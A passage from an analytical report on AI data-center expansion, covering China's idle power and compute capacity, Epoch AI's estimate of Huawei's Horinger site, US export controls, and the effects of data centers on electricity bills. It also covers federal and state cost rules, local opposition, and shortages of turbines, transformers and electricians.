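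According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the program also aimed to raise total national computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025. Such a target gives local officials a reason to install computers even if nobody is ready to use them.

### What overbuilding costs

Idle capacity is clearest in coal and other thermal power, where capacity grew by 6.3% in 2025 but output fell by 0.7%. Across all power plants, average running time fell by 312 hours to 3,119, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, it was 214 hours lower than in the same months of 2025. Some of that decline is harmless, because solar farms can't run at night, so adding more of them lowers the average.

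Idle plants also give a region the spare capacity to connect a large customer quickly, which PJM can't do. But in China, state companies, their banks and electricity customers have to pay for plants that rarely run.

China also wastes some of its renewable power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that wind and solar had grown faster than the grid, so operators have had to switch off more wind and solar output and can't always get power to the east. Losing 1% of China's 2025 wind and solar output would waste about 23 TWh, enough to supply a constant 2.6 GW load for a year.

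The IEA also expected China to invest more than $54 billion in coal power in 2025. It thought spending on that scale pointed to a deeper reliance on coal plants than using them to cover windless evenings. The United States is moving in the same direction with gas. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that the IEA expects demand from data centers to push US investment in fossil-fuel power plants above China's in 2026.

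Some of the data centers have stood idle too. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited reports in Chinese media that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. This can happen during a chip shortage because many of the new centers had weaker chips or clusters too small to train a large model, so they are of little use to a company that needs better ones.

### How Epoch AI measured Huawei's Horinger site

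Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images can't show the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye estimated their number indirectly for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

1. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity gives a good idea of how much power a building can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.
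2. They looked for signs of use. Blurred colors on some fans showed that they were turning, and vapor rose from some cooling towers. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running and that the fourth would start by December.
3. They allowed for empty racks. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which puts the three running buildings at about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).
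4. They worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. They converted these into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, about 7% of Colossus 2's. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2.

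Horinger isn't unusually small for China. Another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity. It could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

### Why Horinger has so little computing capacity

Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, 5.6 times as much as Horinger. It also does about 2.5 times as much computing with each megawatt. Together these account for the whole gap:

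5.6 × 2.5 = 14.

The next table changes one of these at a time.

| Horinger with | Computing capacity compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| its own chips and power | 7% |
| chips as efficient as Colossus 2's | 18% |
| as much power as Colossus 2 | 40% |

More power would seem to help more than better chips only if Huawei had enough chips to use it. To match Colossus 2 with its current mix of chips, Horinger would need 2.4 GW of IT power, or about 3 GW with cooling. China's average electricity output grew by that much every three weeks in 2025. The site would also need chips equivalent to more than 1.1 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 in all of 2026.

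Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It will make about four times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 million against 1.5 million), and each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia's chips will have roughly 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's.

Huawei is limited most by high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough that it doesn't have to wait. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

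Horinger has also grown slowly. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 MW. xAI had 140 MW running in Memphis in 122 days, using rented generators. Chips may not explain all of that difference, but a shortage of electricity is unlikely to be the cause, because the province exports so much of it.

### What cheap power makes up for

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and outperforms a 72-chip Nvidia system, but it uses about four times the power, according to *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the Nvidia system does 2.6 times as much computing per watt, which is close to the difference between Horinger and Colossus 2.

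At Chinese prices, a company can afford this. Tom's Hardware reported that electricity cost as little as $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions in 2025. If Horinger paid that price and ran its 170 MW all year, its computers would use

170 MW × 8,760 hours × $56 ≈ $83 million

of electricity. Chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would do the same work for about $33 million. The less efficient chips therefore cost an extra $50 million a year, which is less than 1% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost to build and equip.

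Local governments have tried to cover this extra cost. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. Data centers with foreign chips don't qualify. If Horinger got the full discount on a $56 price, it would save about $42 million a year, most of the extra $50 million it spends because its chips are inefficient.

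The electricity discount gives companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which can then use the revenue to develop better chips and software. But it doesn't give Huawei more memory or more advanced factories, so even free electricity wouldn't increase the number of chips.

Cheap power may soon matter more, because Horinger's next building is expected to get less computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the buildings already running. The new building will use the Ascend 950DT, which has smaller processors than the 910C, probably because Chinese factories struggle to make large ones without defects. The comparison somewhat understates the 950DT's performance, since it runs twice as fast on work that can use less precise numbers.

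### How US export controls hold the chip limit in place

US export controls restrict China's chip supply at several points.

- Finished chips. Nvidia can't sell its most capable AI chips in China.
- Factory equipment. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, to fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier until at least 2030.
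- Memory. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the first restriction by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds what Huawei will produce that year. Companies were renting chips abroad while power plants at home ran fewer hours, which is strong evidence that they were short of chips rather than electricity.

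A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. That month, the US government and AI companies also acted against chip smuggling and the use of American models' output to train Chinese models. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on these measures, puts the US lead at the frontier at nine months, up from a previous three to six months. The overseas rule's effect will depend on how many licenses the government grants and whether it can tell who is renting the chips.

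The US government could also loosen the limit. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that wants to keep the controls, considered what would happen if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. With Epoch AI's allowance for everything around the chips, three million of them would need

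3 million × 0.7 kW × 2.5 ≈ 5 GW.

That is about a tenth of the growth in China's average output in 2025. China could probably power those chips quickly, while many US developers would have to wait for a grid connection. A licensing decision in Washington can therefore change China's AI computing capacity more than additional power plants in Inner Mongolia could.

### Is Chinese chip supply catching up?

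Some analysts think the controls are speeding up China's own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in 2025 that Chinese chips had started to run popular models and were beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to check that claim.

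Huawei's output is also growing, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. As China makes more high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system, which could partly make up for each chip's weakness.

Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Export controls may help fix this, because companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to find and report the faults in Huawei's software.

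Progress in China may not close the gap with Nvidia, which is improving too. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic case. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

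A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States in computing after 2030. By then China may have learned to make advanced lithography machines, and power shortages may be holding back US companies more. The argument depends on both happening, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make the machines until after 2030.

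If Chinese chip production grew that fast, China would need much more electricity for AI. At Horinger's current efficiency, 18 million H100-equivalents would draw about 38 GW, or 45 to 53 GW with cooling. One year's chips would then need almost as much power as China added to its average output in 2025, and the country's spare electricity would start to shrink.

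## Who pays, and how states and towns can refuse

A Chinese province has little power to block a project that the central government has planned. In the United States, state regulators, local zoning boards and voters can all stop a data center that already has the federal approvals it needs. Many of them worry about ratepayers, the ordinary customers whose electricity bills pay for the grid. Faster federal approval doesn't address that worry and may only bring projects to state and local decisions sooner.

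A refusal can delay a data center by more time than a federal reform saves. In the first section's example, the grid connection took 48 months. If a town rejects the site in month 12 and the developer has to apply for a new connection elsewhere, the data center starts in month 12 + 48 = 60. That one-year delay cancels out all the time PJM hopes to save with its faster study.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

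A utility recovers the cost of a new line or substation, plus a profit, from its customers over decades. Regulators usually divide that cost among groups of customers according to how much each group uses the grid, so households help pay for an upgrade that one data center made necessary.

Suppose a utility has a million customers, and its existing grid costs $600 million a year, or $600 per customer. A data center then connects and accounts for 20% of the new total demand. Serving it requires a $1 billion grid upgrade, which costs $100 million a year including interest and profit.

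| | Data center pays per year | Each other customer pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | nothing | $600 |
| Everyone shares all costs by use | $140 million | $560 |
| Data center pays for the whole upgrade and its share of the old grid | $220 million | $480 |
| Utility builds the upgrade, but the data center never opens | nothing | $700 |

Sharing the costs lowers bills here because the data center helps pay for the grid that already exists. A bigger upgrade reverses the result. If the upgrade costs U million dollars a year, the other customers together pay

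0.8 × (600 + U) million dollars,

which is more than the original $600 million once U exceeds 150. A $1.5 billion upgrade is the break-even point, and a $3 billion upgrade would raise each bill to $720.

The last row of the table is the risk of stranded costs. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, points out that US utilities have faced such costs before, when factories closed between the 1970s and the 1990s after the grid had expanded to serve them.

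Data centers can also push up the price of generating capacity, and everyone pays the higher price. If a region buys 100 GW of capacity and new demand raises the price by $10 per megawatt per day, customers pay an extra

100,000 MW × $10 × 365 days = $365 million a year.

A developer who pays for its own substation does not offset this. PJM proposed to address it directly by leaving new large loads out of its capacity auctions from 2029/30 unless they brought their own supply, according to the American Public Power Association. It made the proposal alongside the plan to cut power to new loads first, and FERC rejected most of that plan in October.

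The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) describes how utilities can shift costs to the public through secret contracts with data centers. A utility earns a profit on what it builds, so it has a reason to attract a large customer with a low price and recover the difference from its other customers.

### What has happened to bills so far

The clearest evidence that data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM, a regional grid operator. Its independent market monitor reran the 2025/26 capacity auction without data center demand and found that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay much of it.

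PJM's customers also share the cost of new transmission lines. Maryland doesn't deny that it benefits from them, but state delegate Lorig Charkoudian told Inside Climate News that it is "paying more than our fair share" (*FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*). Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not deal with these costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

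Elsewhere, growing demand seems to have held prices down. The California utility PG&E says that each additional gigawatt of data center demand may cut its customers' monthly bills by roughly 1 to 2%. In Texas, the cost of transmission per megawatt-hour was flat or falling after inflation between 2015 and 2024, even though total spending rose. Both figures come from a memo hosted by the developer CloudHQ, so they may have been selected to favor data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases.

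The two sets of findings are compatible. A region with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, as in the second row of the table, while PJM has to buy scarce new capacity at a high price. The earlier good results may therefore be a poor guide to the next few years, since *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will cause 61 to 70% of US demand growth through 2035.

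### Which federal answers bind anyone

Washington has produced four answers since March 2026, and only BAAJA's cost rule is law.

| Measure | Who would pay, and for what | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | signatories, for generation and delivery | no |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | data centers of 100 MW or more, for generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | passed the House; would only make states consider the standard |
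| GRID Savings Act | loads of 150 MW or more, for certain transmission upgrades | a bill; would bind large loads through FERC rules |
| BAAJA's cost rule | data centers and cryptocurrency miners, for transmission | yes, once FERC writes the rule |

Seven large technology companies signed the pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They agreed to accept separate electricity rates and to pay for the capacity built for them whether or not they used it, according to congress.wiki's *Expressing the sense of Congress that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The pledge now has about 200 signatories, including utilities and Republican governors. Latitude Media judged that it had "no real teeth", and a company that breaks it risks only bad publicity.

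H.R. 9340 passed the House by 417 to 3 in September. The majority was so large partly because the bill requires little. Each state's regulators would have to consider making data centers pay the full cost of their upgrades, but could decline to do so. The sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, said the bill "does not impose a federal mandate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). Analysts quoted in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing.

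Senator Heinrich's GRID Savings Act is narrower but firmer. For two decades, companies building new power plants have had to pay for the grid upgrades those plants need, and the bill would apply the same approach to very large customers, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act* summary. A developer could also fund a larger transmission upgrade and receive transmission service in return. Of the four measures, this one most directly lets developers pay for speed.

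### What BAAJA's cost rule covers

BAAJA requires these customers to pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office said the payments would be made over ten years. FERC's final rule isn't due until about March 2028, so the new charges will probably start late in the decade.

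Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a much broader duty, telling reporters that anyone developing a data center must now "develop power to supply it" and make sure that local electricity prices don't rise, according to ABC News. Shortly before the Senate passed the bill, however, Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, found that it gave firm instructions only for transmission, which makes up about 15% of a retail electricity bill. For the other 85%, including power plants and local wires, the legislation mostly offered policies that states could choose to adopt. Goggin and colleagues, who are friendlier to the law, also describe that part as a set of options for states. The rule therefore does little about high capacity prices, which are PJM's most expensive problem.

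Kircher and Cha also warned that higher grid charges could push developers toward on-site gas turbines. The charges alone probably won't, because electricity is a small part of what a data center costs. But they give developers another reason to generate their own power, besides avoiding the wait for a grid connection.

Congress may narrow the rule before FERC has written it. On 3 December, the day the president signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill to exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications and similar services. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the House is likely to vote on 8 December and that the bill needs a two-thirds majority there. Earthjustice warned that the wording might cover cloud companies and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. If it does, the rule would still apply to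 training sites but would exempt much of inference, which Smith and colleagues expect to use about 80% of AI servers' power in 2030.

Even without the exemption, households would save little. Kolus and colleagues estimated that the parts of BAAJA they modeled, including faster construction of power lines and pipelines, would cut the average household's electricity bill by $41 to $66 in 2035, or about $3 to $6 a month.

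### State tariffs with minimum payments and exit fees

States can make developers' promises enforceable through a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms that a utility must apply to its biggest customers. Latitude Media counted 18 states with a tariff designed for data centers, half under Democratic governors and half under Republicans. The typical tariff applies from 50 MW up, so it covers smaller sites than either bill in Congress would.

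Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark*, a report on Mississippi, recommends most of the usual terms:

- a minimum contract length;
- a minimum monthly charge, which the customer owes even if it uses less power;
- an exit fee for leaving early;
- collateral, which the utility can keep if the customer fails to pay.

Ohio's minimum charge, in effect since July 2025, requires new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A developer who reserves 500 MW and uses 200 MW pays for 425 MW. Virginia will start a similar system in January 2027 for new customers of at least 25 MW, with 14-year contracts.

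These terms protect ratepayers if the utility builds for a customer who never arrives, as in the last row of the table. They also discourage developers from reserving power they may not need. After Ohio's regulators approved the tariff, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which should help developers who are ready to build.

Even with a tariff, regulators must decide which costs a data center caused. A new power line may serve a campus, replace old equipment and relieve congestion for a whole county. The economist Severin Borenstein argued in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" isn't a simple solution. Households pay the rest if regulators charge a data center too little, but charging too much may send the project and its tax revenue to another state.

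### How towns refuse

On private land, a data center usually needs zoning approval from a city or county. Local officials can refuse to rezone the land, deny a special permit or declare a moratorium, which temporarily halts new applications. St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. BAAJA speeds up federal reviews but doesn't remove these local powers. Still, The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026) warned that the law could make projects in Utah harder for residents to fight.

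The losses are large enough to matter nationally. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted at least 25 US projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have used at least 4.7 GW, well above the 2.8 GW planned for the federal sites at Paducah and Savannah River. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Both totals overstate the permanent loss, because some developers return with a new design or build elsewhere. After Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a campus called Project Blue in August 2025, its developer pursued the project outside the city limits with a design that used less water.

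Opposition to data centers has grown. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports a poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In Virginia, where people have the most experience of data centers, only 35% of voters would be comfortable with a new one in their community, down from 69% in 2023, according to Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*.

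### The November elections and calls for a national moratorium

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Kircher and Cha cite. Anger over data centers and electricity prices also helped Democrats who promised to restrain the industry, the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Electricity prices were also rising for other reasons, so it is hard to say how many votes were due to data centers alone.

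Some members of Congress want to stop construction everywhere. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. In June 2026 Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, did the same during a debate on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he considered far too weak. PYMNTS's *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, replied that a halt would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Kathy Castor, the bill's Democratic sponsor, thought a complete halt was impractical. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted Congress to pass the bill before allowing more construction.

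A national moratorium looks unlikely while President Trump can veto it. Local moratoriums don't require action by Congress, and they can make zoning the slowest step at a site that already has power.

### Does paying buy consent?

Developers can afford the higher charges. The extra $35 billion under BAAJA averages $3.5 billion a year. If US AI data centers reach 50 GW in 2030 and each gigawatt costs its owner $10 billion a year, as assumed earlier, the extra charge would be less than 1% of the owners' annual costs. Google, Microsoft and the industry's trade group all supported the Ratepayer Protection Act in June, which suggests they are willing to pay higher grid charges in return for political support.

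Polls suggest that money will win over only some opponents. In February 2026, 70% of Wisconsin voters said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to Brookings, but only 35% agreed that data centers drive up the cost of electricity for everyone else. So at least half of the critics did not agree with the complaint that a cost rule addresses. Residents also object to noise, water use and air pollution, which mostly affect people living nearby, while lower grid charges benefit customers across the state.

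Opposition also rose in the same year that companies signed the pledge and states adopted tariffs. Few customers can have seen a benefit yet, and opposition might have grown even faster without these measures, so the rise doesn't show that they failed. Direct benefits for the host town may work better. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, expects some of BAAJA's less noticed provisions to change the industry's relationship with local communities.

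A developer's offer to pay is more likely to persuade state regulators than a zoning board. Regulators are charged with protecting ratepayers, and they can put the developer's promise into a binding contract. A zoning board hears from the neighbors, and a developer who has paid for all the new power lines may still have to move the turbines, use less water or find another town.

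## Limits that permits and power policy leave in place

A developer who has a town's approval, every permit and a promised grid connection still needs equipment, workers and chips. Money can increase the supply of turbines, transformers and electricians, but slowly. Energy policy has little influence over the supply of advanced chips, and no policy can greatly shorten the time it takes to test a building or send a signal across the country.

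### Gas turbines are mostly sold out through 2030

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. Annual demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 GW, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before COVID-19, and delivery times have reached five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Writing for the energy training company EUCI in August, Jaffe (2026) compared the makers' order books.

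| Maker | Order book | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | orders and reservations |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | backlog of orders |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW | large turbines only |

The wait has grown longer. GE Vernova (2025) expected to end that year with about 80 GW under contract. It now expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Production is growing much more slowly. GE Vernova (2026) makes turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year and plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will deliver

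22 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 103 GW

from 2027 through 2030. The remaining 27 GW would take up most of 2031, so a developer who orders a large turbine today probably won't have it running by 2030.

Some of these orders may disappear. Customers can reserve a production slot before they have hired a builder or found fuel, often by paying 20 to 25% of the turbine's price, according to GE Vernova (2026). That is a far larger commitment than a $10,000 grid application, so turbine orders should contain fewer duplicates than utilities' forecasts do. A data center company may be able to pay for an earlier slot, since S&P Global reported in June that Siemens Energy's customers have been willing to pay extra for speed. This would get one project its turbine sooner but wouldn't increase the total supply of turbines.

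### Why federal money does little for turbines

Turbine makers don't seem to be short of money. GE Vernova is paying for its expansion with customers' deposits. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. A cheaper loan wouldn't change much for such a company.

Turbine makers' fear of building too much better explains the slow expansion. US developers added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS, and then orders collapsed. A government promise to buy turbines in the 2030s would lower that risk, but most of the extra turbines would arrive after 2030.

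Section 3 of Executive Order 14318 allows for such promises. It directs the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, including factories that make turbines, transformers, switchgear or chips. The support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. But the order sets no amount or deadline, and the support can only come from money that Congress provides.

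The president also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government finance industries it considers essential to national defense. In *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in April, he found that US companies could not supply enough grid equipment in time without federal help. He authorized the Energy Department to buy equipment, commit to future purchases or finance factories. A companion determination covers large energy projects, and turbine factories could also be eligible for funding, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects*.

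Much of the money announced since then is for other things. In June the department offered up to $500 million for coal plants and a coal export terminal (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, 2026). In October it offered up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). It also plans to help expand transmission in Virginia and West Virginia (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026), which could help the Northern Virginia market but won't produce more turbines.

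The Defense Production Act also lets the government move some orders ahead of others. If the government put data centers first, other customers would wait longer. Only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracts are for data centers, and the rest are for utilities and other traditional customers.

### Transformers may be about to get easier to buy

A large data center needs transformers to lower the voltage of the power it receives. It also needs switchgear, which is the set of breakers and switches that control and protect its circuits. A power plant that feeds the high-voltage grid also needs a transformer to raise the voltage.

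The 2025 figures below come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the research firm Rystad Energy, as summarized in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*.

| Equipment | Average wait, mid-2025 | Wait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks | 2 to 3 years; 3 to 6 years for some of the largest |
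| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage systems |

The wait for transformers hasn't clearly shortened, since 128 weeks is about two and a half years. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (2025) reports that it has exceeded 100 weeks since 2023. But Rystad found that waits had almost stopped growing, and thought they could ease from their peak within a year. Switchgear may already be easier to get, although the two figures probably cover different mixes of equipment.

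Transformer and switchgear makers are expanding, and the United States is adding the most capacity. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, about 4% more than the 4,700 GVA a year that the world's factories could already make. One GVA of transformers can carry roughly 1 GW. GE Vernova's output of one common type of switchgear is growing faster, from about 9,000 units in 2025 to 10,500 in 2026, as the company adds shifts and automation.

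A 4% increase can still help because the shortage is partly regional. Factories in Turkey, China, South Korea and India have spare capacity. One Chinese maker, JSHP, has reportedly delivered the highest-voltage US transformers in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years.

Washington could therefore increase the supply of transformers fastest by making imports easier. Imports were expected to provide about 80% of US power transformers in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*. But federal policy is moving toward restricting imports. Wood Mackenzie expected new tariffs to lengthen waits while suppliers adjusted, and Executive Order 14421 could block some foreign equipment. The government has a security reason for this, because a country that depends on a rival for transformers may struggle to replace them in a war.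 However, this protection delays deliveries now, and the new US factories will take years to replace the imports.

Federal grants for the supply chain are small compared with the expansions major manufacturers have announced, which are worth about $4 billion. In October the Energy Department offered $237 million, including up to $50 million to repair and reuse old equipment and up to $187 million for US-made materials and parts (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026)). The repair money may help first, because refurbishing a transformer doesn't require a new factory.

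### Training an electrician takes years

Labor shortages are harder to measure than equipment waits. A contractor who can't find enough electricians usually still starts the job, then pays overtime or finishes late. Substations, chip factories and data centers also compete for the same electricians. Rystad found that transformer factories are short of skilled workers too, which could slow the expansions that are meant to end the equipment shortage.

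US electricians usually train for four or five years, as do the workers who build and repair power lines. An apprentice who starts a five-year program in January 2027 will finish in January 2032. Apprentices do useful work long before they finish, but they need experienced people to supervise them, which limits how many a contractor can take on.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to draw up a plan to reach more than a million new active apprentices across all trades. The plan could add junior workers before 2030, but few of the extra electricians will be fully qualified by then.

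Immigration could bring in experienced workers sooner. The United States has no visa designed for electricians, and its main visa for skilled professionals generally requires a degree. Enforcement has also disrupted construction. In September 2025, immigration officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Korean, at a battery plant under construction in Georgia. Hyundai, one of the plant's owners, expected the raid to delay the project by at least two months. Admitting the specialists who install factory machines is one of the few labor measures that can work within a year.

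### How on-site gas led to another queue

Developers turned to on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection. By mid-2026, data centers accounted for about 23 GW of GE Vernova's contracts, and the wait for a turbine had grown longer than many waits for a grid connection.

In the first section's example, the grid connection took 48 months and the turbine took 42, so a developer who ran entirely on gas could start six months sooner. If the turbine took five years to arrive, as Mitsubishi Power reported in July 2026, the developer would start a year later than with the grid, and a faster air permit wouldn't help.

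Aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller and use aircraft engine technology, are quicker to install than the largest models, but they also have a queue. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them and shipped 16. It took orders for 52 of its larger turbines and shipped 13, so orders were about four times shipments for both types.

### Engines, fuel cells, batteries and solar

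A developer doesn't have to wait for any particular source of power. It can choose whichever arrives first:

start date = max(permit, transformers, chips, fastest source of power).

Suppose a developer's permit takes 24 months, the transformers 30 and the chips 12. For power, the developer can choose between a grid connection that takes 48 months, a large turbine that takes 60 and a set of gas engines that takes 20. Choosing the engines over the grid brings the start date forward from month 48 to month 30, with the transformers now the limit. The long wait for a turbine doesn't affect this developer because the engines are available sooner.

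Several substitutes are already in use or on order:

- Gas engines work like very large truck engines. A 1 GW site would need 250 engines of 4 MW each, plus spares. In October 2025 the power company VoltaGrid agreed to supply Oracle's data centers with 2.3 GW from gas engines.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. In 2025 Bloom Energy said it could power an entire data center for Oracle within 90 days. It planned to double its factory's output to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.
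- Turbines from smaller makers give buyers another choice. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US turbine orders.
- Solar panels and batteries are available in much larger quantities, and developers can combine them with gas. OpenAI's Abilene campus, for example, was to use solar and storage projects elsewhere on the Texas grid as well as gas generators on site, according to CSIS.

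Solar alone can't easily replace a turbine. In a sunny place, a solar farm averages about a quarter of its rated output over a year. A 1 GW data center therefore needs about 4 GW of panels, plus around 16 GWh of batteries to supply it for 16 hours. The panels would cover 30 square miles or more, and that much land is easier to find in West Texas than in Northern Virginia. The site would still need another power source during a cloudy week. But solar and batteries can reduce how often a site needs its gas engines, which makes it easier to stay within an air permit.

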